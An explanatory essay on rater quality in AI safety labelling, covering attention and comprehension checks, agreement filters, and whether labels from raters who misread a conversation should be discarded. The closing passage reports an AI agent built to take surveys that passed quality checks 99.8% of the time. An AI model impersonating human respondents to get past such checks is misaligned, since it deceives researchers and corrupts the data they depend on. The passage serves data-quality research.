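# Should safety labels from raters who misunderstood the conversation be discarded?

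## What are safety labels, and how does a check decide which ones are kept?

Safety labels are human judgements about whether a conversation with an AI system, or one reply in it, is safe, unsafe or unclear. Companies and universities collect them from raters, who are paid or recruited to read conversations and answer questions about them. Raters also give preference labels by reading two or more replies to the same message and choosing the better one. Developers use both kinds of label to train and test AI systems. Because some raters skim, misunderstand or click at random, many projects include checks, such as an item that tells the rater which button to press, and delete the labels of people who fail. It is not clear whether the remaining labels are more valid or only come from fewer kinds of people.

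### Raters and their work

Many raters are members of the public who sign up for short online research tasks on platforms such as Prolific. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, had 599 of them judge whether AI assistants gave away private information. Other raters are specialists. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle adolescents' mental health, three clinicians from a group of ten rated each conversation. Projects often treat a specialist's judgement, called the expert label, as the right answer. Commercial raters include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and people who recently earned advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Raters read both synthetic and real material. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models.

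Raters usually see a plain screen. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbots and users with delusions, it showed the whole conversation on the left, with the exchange to judge highlighted, and questions on the right, one at a time. Tamber and colleagues gave their raters more to do. They read a short scene-setting story, the user's instruction, and two messages an AI assistant might send. For each message, they marked whether it leaked something sensitive and whether it left out something the task needed. Then they picked the better message and wrote down why.

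Safety labels are mostly used to build guardrails, classifiers that screen a chatbot's incoming and outgoing messages. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) gathered 32,460 conversations from nine older datasets and had three AI models relabel them all. They kept the models' label when all three agreed. Human raters settled the other 12,327 conversations, which were the hardest to label clearly. Training on part of this collection raised the accuracy of one open guardrail, Llama Guard 3, from 70% to 88% on conversations held back for testing. The training and test labels came from the same process, so if the raters consistently made a mistake, the guardrail would learn it and the test would count it as correct.

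Preference labels take a longer route, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect preference labels and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally they adjust the language model so that its replies earn high scores from the reward model. The usual way to turn choices into scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

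P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r is the score of a reply. Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. In the basic version, a choice by a rater who misread the conversation counts as much as any other. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that the score also reflects the rater's psychology and culture, and the interface they used.

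### Four causes of an odd label

In an invented case, a user wants to slip a sleeping pill to a neighbour's dog that barks all night. The AI replies, "No. Half a tablet can kill a small dog. Keep a log of the barking and take it to the council." The instructions tell raters to judge only the AI's reply. The expert label is "safe", but four raters mark the reply "unsafe".

All four raters chose "unsafe", so their labels are identical in the spreadsheet, but they had different reasons. The first had not read the conversation and had been pressing "unsafe" for the last twenty minutes. The second missed the "No" and thought half a tablet was a recommended dose. The third understood the conversation but misread the task and judged the user's message, which was harmful because it was about drugging someone else's dog. The fourth understood both the conversation and the instructions, but thought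 a furious, sleepless person should not learn how little it takes to kill the dog, whatever advice comes afterwards.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, found that some raters misread the task in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each labelled the same 350 conversations. These raters systematically marked a conversation unsafe when the user behaved badly and the AI's reply was harmless. They note that many safety datasets use a single label for a user's message and the reply together, which makes this confusion more likely. *GrandGuard* (2026), a dataset on risks to older users of chatbots, has separate labels for the message and the reply.

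Oesterling and colleagues sort disagreement a little differently. They group misunderstanding and poor execution as "operational failures", separate from differing values and ambiguous policy. Ambiguity complicates the dog example. If the instructions never said whether a dangerous fact makes a reply unsafe, the rater who worried about the lethal dose has not misread a rule or disagreed with one. Clarifying the instructions would mean deciding whose worry counts, and Oesterling and colleagues concede that the line between ambiguity and values is often blurry.

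Labelling studies often find both errors and differences in judgement. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), people reviewed safety labels that the researchers had already assigned. They endorsed 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones, partly because some of them thought a fictional or softened scenario kept its harmful intent. The researchers excluded nobody and attributed the disputes to a mix of errors in the samples and different readings of the rubric. The clinicians in *SAFE-Teen*, despite their expertise, also found it hard to agree on how a chatbot should balance different approaches to safety, which the researchers attribute to differences in values, priorities and assumptions.

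### Satisficing

Survey researchers have a standard explanation for why people answer questions without reading them properly. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon argued that people have limited mental resources and settle for what is good enough, which he called satisficing. Jon Krosnick applied the idea to questionnaires in 1991. To answer well, a respondent has to understand the question, recall what is relevant, weigh it and fit the result to the available options. People who satisfice do some of this carelessly, or skip the recalling and weighing altogether. They take the first option that looks acceptable, agree with whatever statement they are given, or give every item the same answer.

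Krosnick argues that people are more likely to satisfice when a task is harder, and less likely when they have more ability and motivation. Motivation is the easiest of the three to see in data. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, hid a check in a packet of paper questionnaires. Among students with no particular reason to care, 28.7% failed it, compared with 17.5% of students considering a psychology degree and 14.0% of unmotivated students who filled in the packet under supervision.

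Ability is harder to deal with. A long conversation about medication takes more effort to read in a second language, so the theory predicts that a second-language rater will start cutting corners sooner than an equally unmotivated native speaker. A check for low effort will flag both raters.

### Kinds of check

The hidden item that Oppenheimer and colleagues used is called a screener. It looked like a routine question about sports, but the text told participants to ignore the options and click on the title. An instructed-answer item also checks attention, but it openly tells raters which answer to give. Raters for *ConVAWG* (2026), a project on synthetic conversations about violence against women and girls, saw a line headed "attention check" that told them to tick the box beside a quoted utterance. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) included three such items in each bundle of 30 posts,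 each stating which label to choose.

Items that tell the rater which answer to give test very little. *Attention Check Items and Instructions in Online Surveys* (Shamon and Berning, 2020) divides answering into comprehension, retrieval, judgement and response, and explains that a person can follow such an instruction without retrieval or judgement. Passing shows only that the rater looked at that item, so the rater who mistook half a tablet for a dose could pass, and so could the one who judged the user. Screeners are wordier, so a weak reader may fail one by misreading it.

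A person has to think about a known-answer item to answer it properly. In a survey, the item might be a statement such as "I was born on February 30th". In labelling work, it is a conversation whose label the researchers decided beforehand and which they mixed in with the rest. February 30th doesn't exist, but the reply about the dog is "safe" because experts decided it was, so a rater who understood it and disagreed will fail. Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* rules out any nonsensical item for which a participant could justify a different answer. Applied to safety labelling, that rule would exclude most borderline conversations.

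Comprehension checks can detect raters who misread the text ("Did the AI advise giving the dog a pill?") or the task ("Whose message are you judging?"). Before starting work, the raters in *Lost in Delusion* labelled several examples and saw the correct answer with a written justification after each, which trained them as much as it tested them. Prolific's rules are more lenient for failed comprehension checks than for failed attention checks. Researchers must let participants reread the information and give them at least two tries, and may never reject their work for failing. Researchers may reject work for failed attention checks, but in studies of five minutes or longer, only after two failures.

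Researchers can also look for signs of careless rating after the labels are collected, without adding special items. A rater who labels a two-page conversation in three seconds has not read it. Giving every item the same answer, known as straight-lining, is also suspicious, but it can have innocent explanations. For example, if every user in a dataset asks for something harmful, a rater who judges the users' messages will mark every conversation unsafe.

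Agreement-based filters score raters by how well their labels fit everyone else's, and remove the lowest scorers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three. The simplest averages a rater's Cohen's kappa with each of the others:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance matters a lot when one answer is rare. Tamber and colleagues' raters agreed 75.8% of the time on whether a message left out something the task needed, but they marked only 16.5% of messages that way. Two people who ticked the box at random at that rate would agree 72.4% of the time (0.165² + 0.835²), so kappa is only 0.12. A careful rater can therefore get a poor score on a dataset where nearly everything is safe. MACE, another filter, is a statistical model in which a rater either gives the true label or spams according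 to some habit. It estimates from the labels alone how often each rater gives the true label. CrowdTruth multiplies a rater's agreement with other raters by their agreement with the pooled label, and adjusts for ambiguous items.

| Check | Did not read | Misread the text | Misread the task | Understood and disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed answer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Screener | Yes | Sometimes | No | No |
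| Comprehension question about the conversation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Comprehension question about the instructions | If they skipped the instructions | No | Yes | No |
| Reading time | If they were fast | No | No | No |
| Straight-lining | If they repeated one answer | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Known-answer item | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement-based filter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

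*Which raters each check could flag. How often it does so in practice is a separate matter.*

The most widely applicable checks are also the ones that flag honest disagreement, and a low score on any of them doesn't show what caused it.

### What researchers delete

A failed check can remove one label or several hundred. Tamber and colleagues reviewed each judgement marked "unsure" and dropped it once they had confirmed it. Where a rater had clearly rushed, they discarded all of that person's answers about the conversation. They also had an AI model grade the written explanations, checked by hand the raters with many poor ones, and removed all the work of those whose problems were confirmed. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* discarded the labels of participants who failed two of the three checks in a bundle. If a participant selected and copied text, a possible sign of using a chatbot, it discarded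 only the labels flagged for this.

Discarding all of a rater's labels assumes that a lapse on one item is evidence about the quality of the others. If that assumption is wrong, the number of sound labels lost depends on how many items the rater judged. A rater contributed about six judgements on average to PrivacyAlign, and 350 to DICES.

Replacing a rater is harder to spot than deleting their labels. A Prolific participant who fails a comprehension check twice has to return the task, and the researcher can give the place to someone else. The finished dataset then has its full number of raters and no deleted labels, so nobody can tell who else tried unless the researchers report the returns.

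The case for exclusion starts from the claim that people who fail a check add noise. Oppenheimer and colleagues repeated a classic experiment in which people will pay more for a drink from a fancy resort than from a run-down grocery store. They found no effect across all 213 participants. The effect was clear among those who passed the screener ($3.04 for the resort against $2.05 for the store), while the answers of those who failed varied widely. The difference between those who passed and those who failed was not itself statistically reliable. The researchers also considered that people who failed might not care where a drink comes from, in which case deleting them would remove a real difference between people. So in a second experiment they made everyone who failed try again until they passed, and these participants then showed the effect too ($3.23 against $2.13). This supports the noise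 explanation, but it also means that the people whom exclusion would have removed were able to give good answers.

An experimenter who repeats a classic study knows roughly how attentive people will respond, but there may be no such benchmark for a contested conversation. Fleisig and colleagues found that agreement-based filters "often remove annotators who disagree instead of spam annotators". People who defend excluding raters who fail a check see failure as a sign that the rater didn't mean their answer, and expect the remaining labels to be closer to what careful readers think. Critics suspect that the careful readers who remain are disproportionately people who read the task's language easily and tend to agree with one another.

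## Is a misunderstanding always an error?

A rater who misreads a conversation doesn't always give a wrong label. Whether the label is wrong depends on the target quantity, which is what the labels are meant to estimate. A company may want to know whether a reply breaks its written policy. A researcher may want to know what a population, such as adults in one country, would think of the reply if they understood it. A developer may want to know how the reply affects the people who read it, including those who misunderstand it.

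### One joke and three target quantities

Suppose a user with a heavy cold asks a chatbot whether to take two cold remedies at once. Both contain paracetamol, and an overdose can destroy the liver. The chatbot replies, "Great plan. Who needs a liver?" Of 100 raters, 85 recognise a sarcastic no. The other 15 take it as a yes and mark the reply unsafe. Another 17 recognise the sarcasm but also mark the reply unsafe, because they think it's no way to answer a sick person, which brings the total to 32 "unsafe" labels.

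If the company's policy forbids recommending dangerous combinations of medicines, the right label is "safe", because the chatbot was warning the user against one. The 15 literal readers are wrong, and so are the 17 who understood the joke and disliked it, because the policy doesn't forbid bad jokes. A comprehension check would catch only the literal readers. If the policy also covered replies that a user could easily mistake for a recommendation, "unsafe" would be correct, and the literal readers would have chosen it by accident.

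The literal readers also made an error if the target is the informed judgement of a population, because they judged advice that the chatbot never gave. Deleting their labels leaves 17 "unsafe" labels out of 85, or 20%. That figure is right only if the literal readers would have objected at the same rate as everyone else once someone had explained the joke. Perhaps most of them read English as a second language and are tired of having to decode jokes about serious matters. If nine of the 15 would still object, the true figure is 26%. Deleting the labels gives 20% and keeping them gives 32%, so each estimate is off by six percentage points.

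If the aim is to measure the effect on readers, the 15 misreadings are the most important data in the set. They suggest that about one reader in seven could come away believing that a chatbot had approved an overdose. Deleting them would leave only the raters who understood the joke. The misreading matters more here than the label. These 15 raters marked the reply unsafe because they knew the combination was dangerous. A rater who took the reply as a yes and knew nothing about paracetamol would have marked it safe, even though that rater most resembles the user who would get hurt.

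### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that dataset builders should decide in advance whether they want raters' own opinions. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one belief set out in the guidelines, even if they disagree with it. A social media company needs such labels to enforce its content policy. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, and the labels work like a detailed survey. Röttger and colleagues don't think either approach is better in general, but they criticise most dataset builders for not choosing between them and ending up with labels that neither recorded a clear range of beliefs nor applied one belief consistently.

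They showed the difference by having 60 raters mark the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Twenty raters said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and they agreed 74% of the time on average, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.20. Another twenty received detailed guidelines, and they agreed 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The last twenty had to say whether each post met "the criteria for hate speech", but got only a short definition. They agreed no more than the raters giving their own opinions (73%, kappa 0.15), and the posts that raters disagreed on did not differ systematically between these two groups.

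The experiment was small, and high agreement shows that people applied the same rule but not that the rule was good. Still, it suggests that raters with little guidance fall back on their own views, even when the question sounds objective. Raters in safety work may often get little guidance. Oesterling and colleagues point out that two popular safety datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, provide safe-or-unsafe labels without detailed guidelines. Researchers who give raters a one-line definition and then delete the outliers are holding raters to a rule that the instructions didn't state.

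Discarding labels is easier to justify in prescriptive work, because a rater who misread the text or the rule hasn't done the job. But Röttger and colleagues give two possible explanations for disagreement: raters misapplied the guidelines, or the guidelines were inadequate. Deleting labels helps only in the first case. In DICES, some raters marked replies unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting what the user had said. The expert label was "safe", but Oesterling and colleagues think these raters had a point, since the policy didn't specify whether changing the subject was enough. Deleting their labels as mistakes would have hidden this gap in the policy.

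Descriptive work has no correct labels, so according to Röttger and colleagues, agreement scores can at best show how subjective a task is, not how well raters did it. This undermines filtering raters by agreement or by known-answer items that use contested conversations. It is still fair to ask raters what the text said, because someone who misread it hasn't given an opinion about it. But a rater in a descriptive project is a survey respondent, and deleting a respondent makes the sample less complete.

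Neither approach was designed to measure how a reply affects readers. Röttger and colleagues consider rater errors undesirable even in descriptive work, where they are hard to distinguish from real differences in belief. Someone studying effects would want to record these errors.

### Misreading as evidence of harm

Some raters take other people's misreadings into account. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) collected 5,372 comments from 637 people who rated AI-generated images for safety. One image came from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping". Twenty-eight raters gave violence as a reason for finding it harmful, and four chose "not harmful". One rater wrote that it "shows a man covered in blood". Another had understood the picture but warned, "Without the explanations people will think its blood stains."

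If a comprehension check asked what the red substance in the picture was and accepted only "paint", raters who said "blood" would fail. But someone who saw the picture online without the prompt would have no way of knowing it was paint.

Raters' predictions of how others will react are not a good substitute for counting actual misreadings. Wang and colleagues had raters score each image from 0 to 4 twice, once for how harmful they found it and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. Every ethnic group gave higher scores for others, but the gap ranged from 0.14 among Black raters to 0.39 among Latinx raters. The researchers could not tell whether the groups had different "others" in mind or made different assumptions about the same people.

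Counting misreadings also has a weakness, because raters may misread for reasons that users don't share. Raters get tired, and anyone paid by the item earns more by reading faster. They are also reading someone else's conversation. Wang, Díaz and colleagues explain in *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation* (2024) that the people who wrote the DICES conversations were told to provoke the chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each rater then answered 16 questions about each of the 350 conversations, or 5,600 in all. A user with a cold, by contrast, asks one question about the medicine in their own cupboard, and can ask the chatbot whether it is joking. On this view, the 15 misreadings in the paracetamol case reflect raters' working conditions and are poor evidence of how much danger users face.

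This is a good reason not to treat 15% as the rate among users, but it isn't a good reason to delete the misreadings, because users have their own reasons to misread. They may be feverish, half asleep, reading on a phone in a second language, or hoping for a yes. Raters know that they are looking for something dangerous, which could make them read more carefully than users or see danger in a harmless joke. So the rate among users could be higher or lower than 15%. Deleting all 15 labels amounts to assuming that no user would misread the reply, which is hard to believe when the reply is a sarcastic answer to a medical question.

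A fairly cheap test would be to give similar raters a plain version of the reply, such as "No, both contain paracetamol." If 14 out of 100 misread that too, the cause is the raters or their working conditions, but if only one does, the cause is mostly the joke. Researchers could also shuffle the order of the conversations and vary how they pay raters. Misreadings that become more common late in a session, or disappear under hourly pay, would support the objection. The most direct test would be to have people like the intended users ask the chatbot their own question and then say which medicines they would take. If hardly any of them misread the joke, the objection is right and the 15 labels are noise even for someone studying effects, but if many do, the raters' misreadings were a useful early warning.

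### Who decides that a rater misunderstood?

The paracetamol case is easy because the irony is specified in the example. In a real dataset, someone has to decide what a message meant before concluding that a rater misunderstood it. Researchers often leave this decision to the majority of raters or to experts, and either can be mistaken.

African American English is the best-known example. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two large collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. The more a tweet's wording resembled the dialect, the more likely it was to be labelled offensive or abusive (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35). A model trained on one collection flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English.

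Sap and colleagues then gave new raters 1,351 of the tweets and asked whether anyone could find them offensive. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of answers were "yes", compared with 33.1% among raters who were told the tweet's dialect and instructed to treat it as a clue to the author's race. Some of the original "offensive" labels therefore probably came from people who misunderstood what the words mean in that dialect. Three quarters of the raters described themselves as White, so a speaker of the dialect who found a tweet harmless could easily be the outlier, and an agreement-based filter would count that against them.

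Ignorance of the dialect may not explain the whole drop. Sap and colleagues warn that raters may have been trying not to seem prejudiced, and the note about dialect didn't significantly change whether raters were offended themselves. Later work suggests that attitudes may also matter. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A person with those beliefs may understand a tweet and still mark it toxic, so explaining the dialect to them wouldn't necessarily help.

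Local knowledge can matter more than training. In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) compared how two social work students and two Chicagoans labelled 1,851 tweets with images, posted by young people connected to Chicago gangs. The students got background on the area and its gangs, spent a week observing Twitter accounts and labelled 100 practice posts with feedback. The Chicagoans, recommended by a violence prevention group, got no training in what the labels meant. One of them could tell that a handmade card in a photo came from prison, so she labelled the photo as being about loss. The Chicagoans also knew that "throwing up" a gang's hand sign shows loyalty and "throwing down" the same sign shows contempt.

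On the label for loss, the students' answers correlated more closely with each other (0.82) than the Chicagoans' did (0.66), so a filter that rewarded agreement would have favored the students' labels. On aggression, the students' answers correlated less closely (0.23) than the Chicagoans' (0.54). The Chicagoans admitted to sometimes clicking the wrong label by accident.

Sometimes no rater in the pool has the knowledge needed to understand a message. In *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study of moderation in low-resource languages, someone from the industry described a company that had Kenyan moderators label Swahili dialects they didn't understand. If most raters are guessing, a rater who can read the message may look careless for disagreeing with them.

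One option is to let members of the group in question settle what its language means. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) used six gender-queer raters to judge reclaimed slurs, which are insults that their targets have taken up for themselves, on the principle that whether a use is derogatory depends on how the targeted group sees it. In Wang and colleagues' image study, one prompt and picture involved the n-word. Every Black rater marked the picture safe and everyone else marked it unsafe, so a majority vote would have treated all the Black raters as mistaken. This was probably only about six people, since each picture had about 32 ratings spread over five ethnic groups.

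But group members often disagree too. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women about posts containing slurs that their own communities have reclaimed, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha was no higher than 0.33 on any question, while researchers usually want 0.80. One tweet mocked people for wanting "a lemonade moment". One reader took it as a reference to Beyoncé, another thought it was nonsense, and they gave it opposite labels.

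Chance and colleagues see this disagreement as a real feature of how people interpret reclaimed words. Some of it may be confusion, since the raters had no training and saw short posts without the author's profile or the surrounding conversation. Either way, belonging to the group doesn't guarantee that a rater understood a particular post.

Experts have similar limits. Psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) could not reach reliable consensus on whether AI replies were therapeutically appropriate. Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, studied how well adults and AI systems understand the online language of children born since 2010. 404 Media's *AI Models and Parents Don't Understand 'Let Him Cook'* reported that professional moderators in the study scored 72%, 45% and 38% in three categories, barely better than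 parents (68%, 42% and 35%). A moderator who can't follow what teenagers write to each other can't judge whether a teenage rater who reads it differently is wrong.

The expert labels in DICES come from people who write safety guidelines and oversee safety evaluations for a living. Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes them good judges of how a policy applies, but that they can't be expected to know how every group of users experiences a conversation. They conclude that disagreement with experts should not be the only reason to remove data. That seems right for labels meant to capture population judgements or effects on readers. It is less convincing for labels meant to apply a policy, because the people who wrote the rule are best placed to know what they meant by it, provided they wrote it clearly enough for a rater to follow.

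It can be just as hard to say whether a rater misunderstood the task. The 2025 image study asked people to judge whether pictures were biased, sexually explicit or violent, and told them to focus on the picture. Many judged the prompt as well. "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is. Yikes," one wrote. Others thought a distorted face showed pain, or counted it as harm when a picture didn't match its prompt.

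The person who wrote "Yikes" had clearly noticed the difference between the prompt and the image, and would pass a comprehension check. If they still marked the image unsafe, they would have misapplied the policy. In a survey of what the public considers safe, the same label would show that a racist request matters to people even when the image is harmless. Raters left comments on only about 17% of the images they judged, so most labels came with no indication of whether the rater was trying to apply the policy or giving their own view of safety.

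## Do checks find the raters who did not read or understand?

Since most labels come without an explanation, researchers use checks to identify which raters were paying attention. The best evidence that checks can do this comes from opinion surveys, where researchers have compared how people who passed a screener and people who failed it answered the other questions.

Berinsky, Margolis and Sances made this comparison in *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?* (2014), using Tversky and Kahneman's puzzle about a disease that will kill 600 people unless the government acts. Some participants chose between saving 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Others saw the same options described as deaths, so the certain option was that 400 people would die. People who read the question tend to pick the certain option when the wording is about saving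 lives, and the gamble when it is about deaths. As many as 40% of participants failed a screener, and the wording had a smaller effect on them than on those who passed. This fits the idea that many of the people who failed weren't reading.

Questions that tell people which answer to choose also pick out careless people. Gummer, Roßmann and Silber (2021), in *Using Instructed Response Items as Attention Checks in Web Surveys*, found that people who failed them rushed more, gave the same answer to a series of questions more often, skipped more questions and gave more inconsistent answers.

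An experiment like the disease puzzle can also roughly show how many people failed the check even though they were reading. In an invented example, the wording shifts answers by 30 percentage points among people who passed and by six among those who failed. If everyone who passed read carefully and careless people answered at random, a fifth of those who failed (6/30) read carefully.

### Why one screener is a poor measure

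Pass rates depend heavily on how researchers write the check and where they put it. *Using Effective Attention Checks in Surveys*, by the polling company Morning Consult, describes a check that more than half of respondents failed. Many of them had picked only one of the two items they were told to pick, so they had read at least part of the instruction. In an experiment that another polling company, YouGov, describes in *Attention check placement and formatting*, more people passed when the check came later in the survey and when the question had no line break. A line break in the check doesn't make people less attentive to the rest of the survey. YouGov also concluded that attention comes and goes, so a person who fails on one page may have read the next one properly.

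The 2014 study had found that a single screener measures attention with error, and recommended using several. Berinsky, Margolis and colleagues (2019), in *Using screeners to measure respondent attention on self-administered surveys*, worked out how many. They gave eight screeners to 2,526 Americans. Four screeners each had their own page. The other four, such as "Two is greater than one" and "Obama was the first president", were placed in a grid of ordinary opinion questions. Between 25% and 58% of participants passed each full-page screener, and between 61% and 90% passed each grid item. So at least 65% of participants (90% minus 25%) passed the easiest screener and failed the hardest. A researcher who used only one of these two would have classed most of the sample as attentive with the easiest, or as inattentive with the hardest.

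To combine the eight results, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. Here the ability is attention:

P(pass) = Φ(βθ − α)

θ is a person's attention, which averages 0 across participants and has a standard deviation of 1. α is the difficulty of the item, and β is how strongly passing it depends on attention. Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. Suppose a hard item has a difficulty of 1 and an easy one −1, with β equal to 1 for both. Someone of average attention passes the hard item 16% of the time and the easy one 84% of the time. For someone one standard deviation below average, the figures are 2% and 50%.

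An item gives the most information about people who have a roughly even chance of passing it. The hard item helps distinguish very attentive people from fairly attentive ones, but most people in the lower half fail it, whether they are skimming or not reading at all. The easy item separates skimmers from people who aren't reading, but can't distinguish among people at the top. Berinsky and colleagues found that two full-page screeners and two grid items together worked nearly as well as all eight.

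Their data also show how much the meaning of a failed screener depends on the task. When they ranked participants by their scores on all eight screeners, the wording of the disease puzzle had little effect on the bottom fifth (nine percentage points) and a clear effect on everyone else. But of every 100 participants, 42 failed even the easiest full-page screener. At most 20 of those 42 could be in the bottom fifth, so at least 22 were in groups that had read the puzzle well enough to react to its wording. For the hardest screener, at least 55 of the 75 who failed were in those groups.

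The screeners seem to distinguish careful from careless readers better on a task that needs closer reading. Berinsky and colleagues also asked three opinion questions about economic policy, one with its answer scale reversed, so anyone who skimmed was likely to contradict themselves. They calculated a score that should be about −1 for careful readers and 0 for people who ignore the direction of the scale. The bottom fifth on the screeners scored −0.03, the next fifth −0.47 and the top fifth −0.92. People in the middle had read carefully enough for a short puzzle but often missed a change in the scale. Labelling a long conversation under a written policy is probably more like the second task, because one "No" or one line of the policy can reverse the right answer. A rater careful enough for a short survey could still be too careless for this, and an instructed-answer item won't catch them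 because it is about as easy as a check can be.

### People who were reading but failed

Some false failures happen because people interpret a question in a way its writer didn't expect. Curran and Hauser (2019) had people talk aloud as they responded to statements that no thoughtful person should agree with, such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns". Occasionally people gave valid reasons for the "wrong" answer. Rosenzweig, Edelman and Moss, of the research company CloudResearch, describe two of these reasons. Some people agreed with the leprechaun statement because they were paid every two weeks. Others weren't sure what "parabanjology" was, but thought it sounded interesting and didn't want to rule it out.

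How often this happened varied a lot between statements. Statements written specifically to detect carelessness worked better than ones researchers had borrowed from elsewhere or made up for the occasion. A labelling project that invents its own check just before launch is therefore taking a risk, unless someone first tries the check on a few people and asks them to explain their answers.

Other people understand the check and refuse to comply. *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions* (Silber, Roßmann and Gummer, 2022) reports two web surveys in which most respondents passed, but 61% of those who failed seemed to have done so deliberately. Some people found the checks controlling or annoying. More people passed when the researchers gave an understandable reason for the check, which suggests that some of those who failed had read it.

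The 61% is less certain than it looks, because the researchers relied partly on people's own reports of whether they had complied. Lundmark, Silber and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Types of Attentiveness Measures*, found that such reports predicted correctly only about 70% of the time. They also found that some people deliberately failed bogus items, which contain an absurd statement, so changing the type of check doesn't remove the problem. Paid raters probably refuse to comply with checks less often than survey respondents do, since failing one can cost them their pay. Raters who do refuse may still label conversations well.

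Reading-time checks also fail some people who did read, because researchers have had trouble finding a cutoff that separates careless people from quick ones. Rettig and Blom (2024) concluded that one common indicator of inattention probably misclassifies fast readers. A rater who has already labelled 300 similar conversations may also need less time than the researcher who set the cutoff.

*Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding* (Lundmark, 2025) used 100 data collections with 256,607 respondents to test whether attention checks work. One of the four university laboratories involved had deleted the data of everyone who failed, so nobody can check whether any of those people failed despite paying attention.

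### People who passed but gave bad answers

False passes are easier to study, because researchers keep the data. Pew Research Center's 2020 report *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* examined 62,639 respondents in six online samples. It called respondents bogus if they said they lived outside the country, gave several nonsensical answers to open questions, took the survey more than once, or approved of everything the survey asked about. Of the bogus respondents, 84% passed an attention check that told them to choose "Silver". Another common check flagged people who finished in under three minutes, when the median was seven, and 87% of the bogus respondents passed it. Both checks together were passed by 76%.

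Most bogus respondents passed the check, but they were much more likely to fail it than genuine respondents were. Bogus respondents made up 7% of the sample from a crowdsourcing platform, an average of 5% of three opt-in panels, and an average of 1% of two panels recruited by post. If the six samples were about the same size, around 4% of all respondents were bogus. The 16% of them who failed the "Silver" item would then be about 0.6% of everyone surveyed. Since 1.4% of all respondents failed, only about 0.8% of the genuine respondents did, which would make a bogus respondent about 20 times as likely to fail as a genuine one.

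Attention checks missed these people because they were often reading quite carefully. In the crowdsourced sample, bogus respondents took a median of 701 seconds to finish, versus 489 for everyone else. Pew found that some were trying hard to give answers they thought would be acceptable. The attention and speed checks together removed only 7% of the bogus respondents in that sample, compared with an average of 29% in the other samples. Pew had less precise timings for the crowdsourced sample, which probably made the speed check look worse there. But many raters come from similar platforms, so these checks may also miss most such raters in labelling projects.

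Another question in the same polls drew many more doubtful answers. Between 15% and 19% of opt-in respondents told Pew Research Center that they were closely following a change to China's criminal procedure law, which American news outlets had barely covered. Some may have wanted to look well informed, and others may say yes to almost anything. Both kinds of respondent could still choose "Silver". A rater who tends to say yes could follow every instruction and still agree too readily when asked whether a reply is harmful.

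Raters with poor English can also pass checks without understanding the conversation. In *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the psychologist Leib Litman told the Association for Psychological Science that respondents who look like bots are often people in other countries who speak little English and want the money. Someone with basic English can follow an instruction to pick a colour or tick the box marked "unsafe" without understanding a sarcastic conversation about medicine.

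Careless people can also pass checks. Kay (2025) examined how people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, answered pairs of personality items with opposite meanings. People who agree with one item should tend to disagree with the other, but answers were positively correlated for more than 96% of the pairs. One likely reason is that some people give the same answer to every item, or alternate between "Agree" and "Strongly agree" to make this less obvious. Common attention checks did not solve the problem.

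### AI-generated answers

Passing a quality check no longer even proves that a person answered. Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that takes surveys on its own and tested it against a wide range of these checks in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. The agent passed 99.8% of the time in 6,000 trials.

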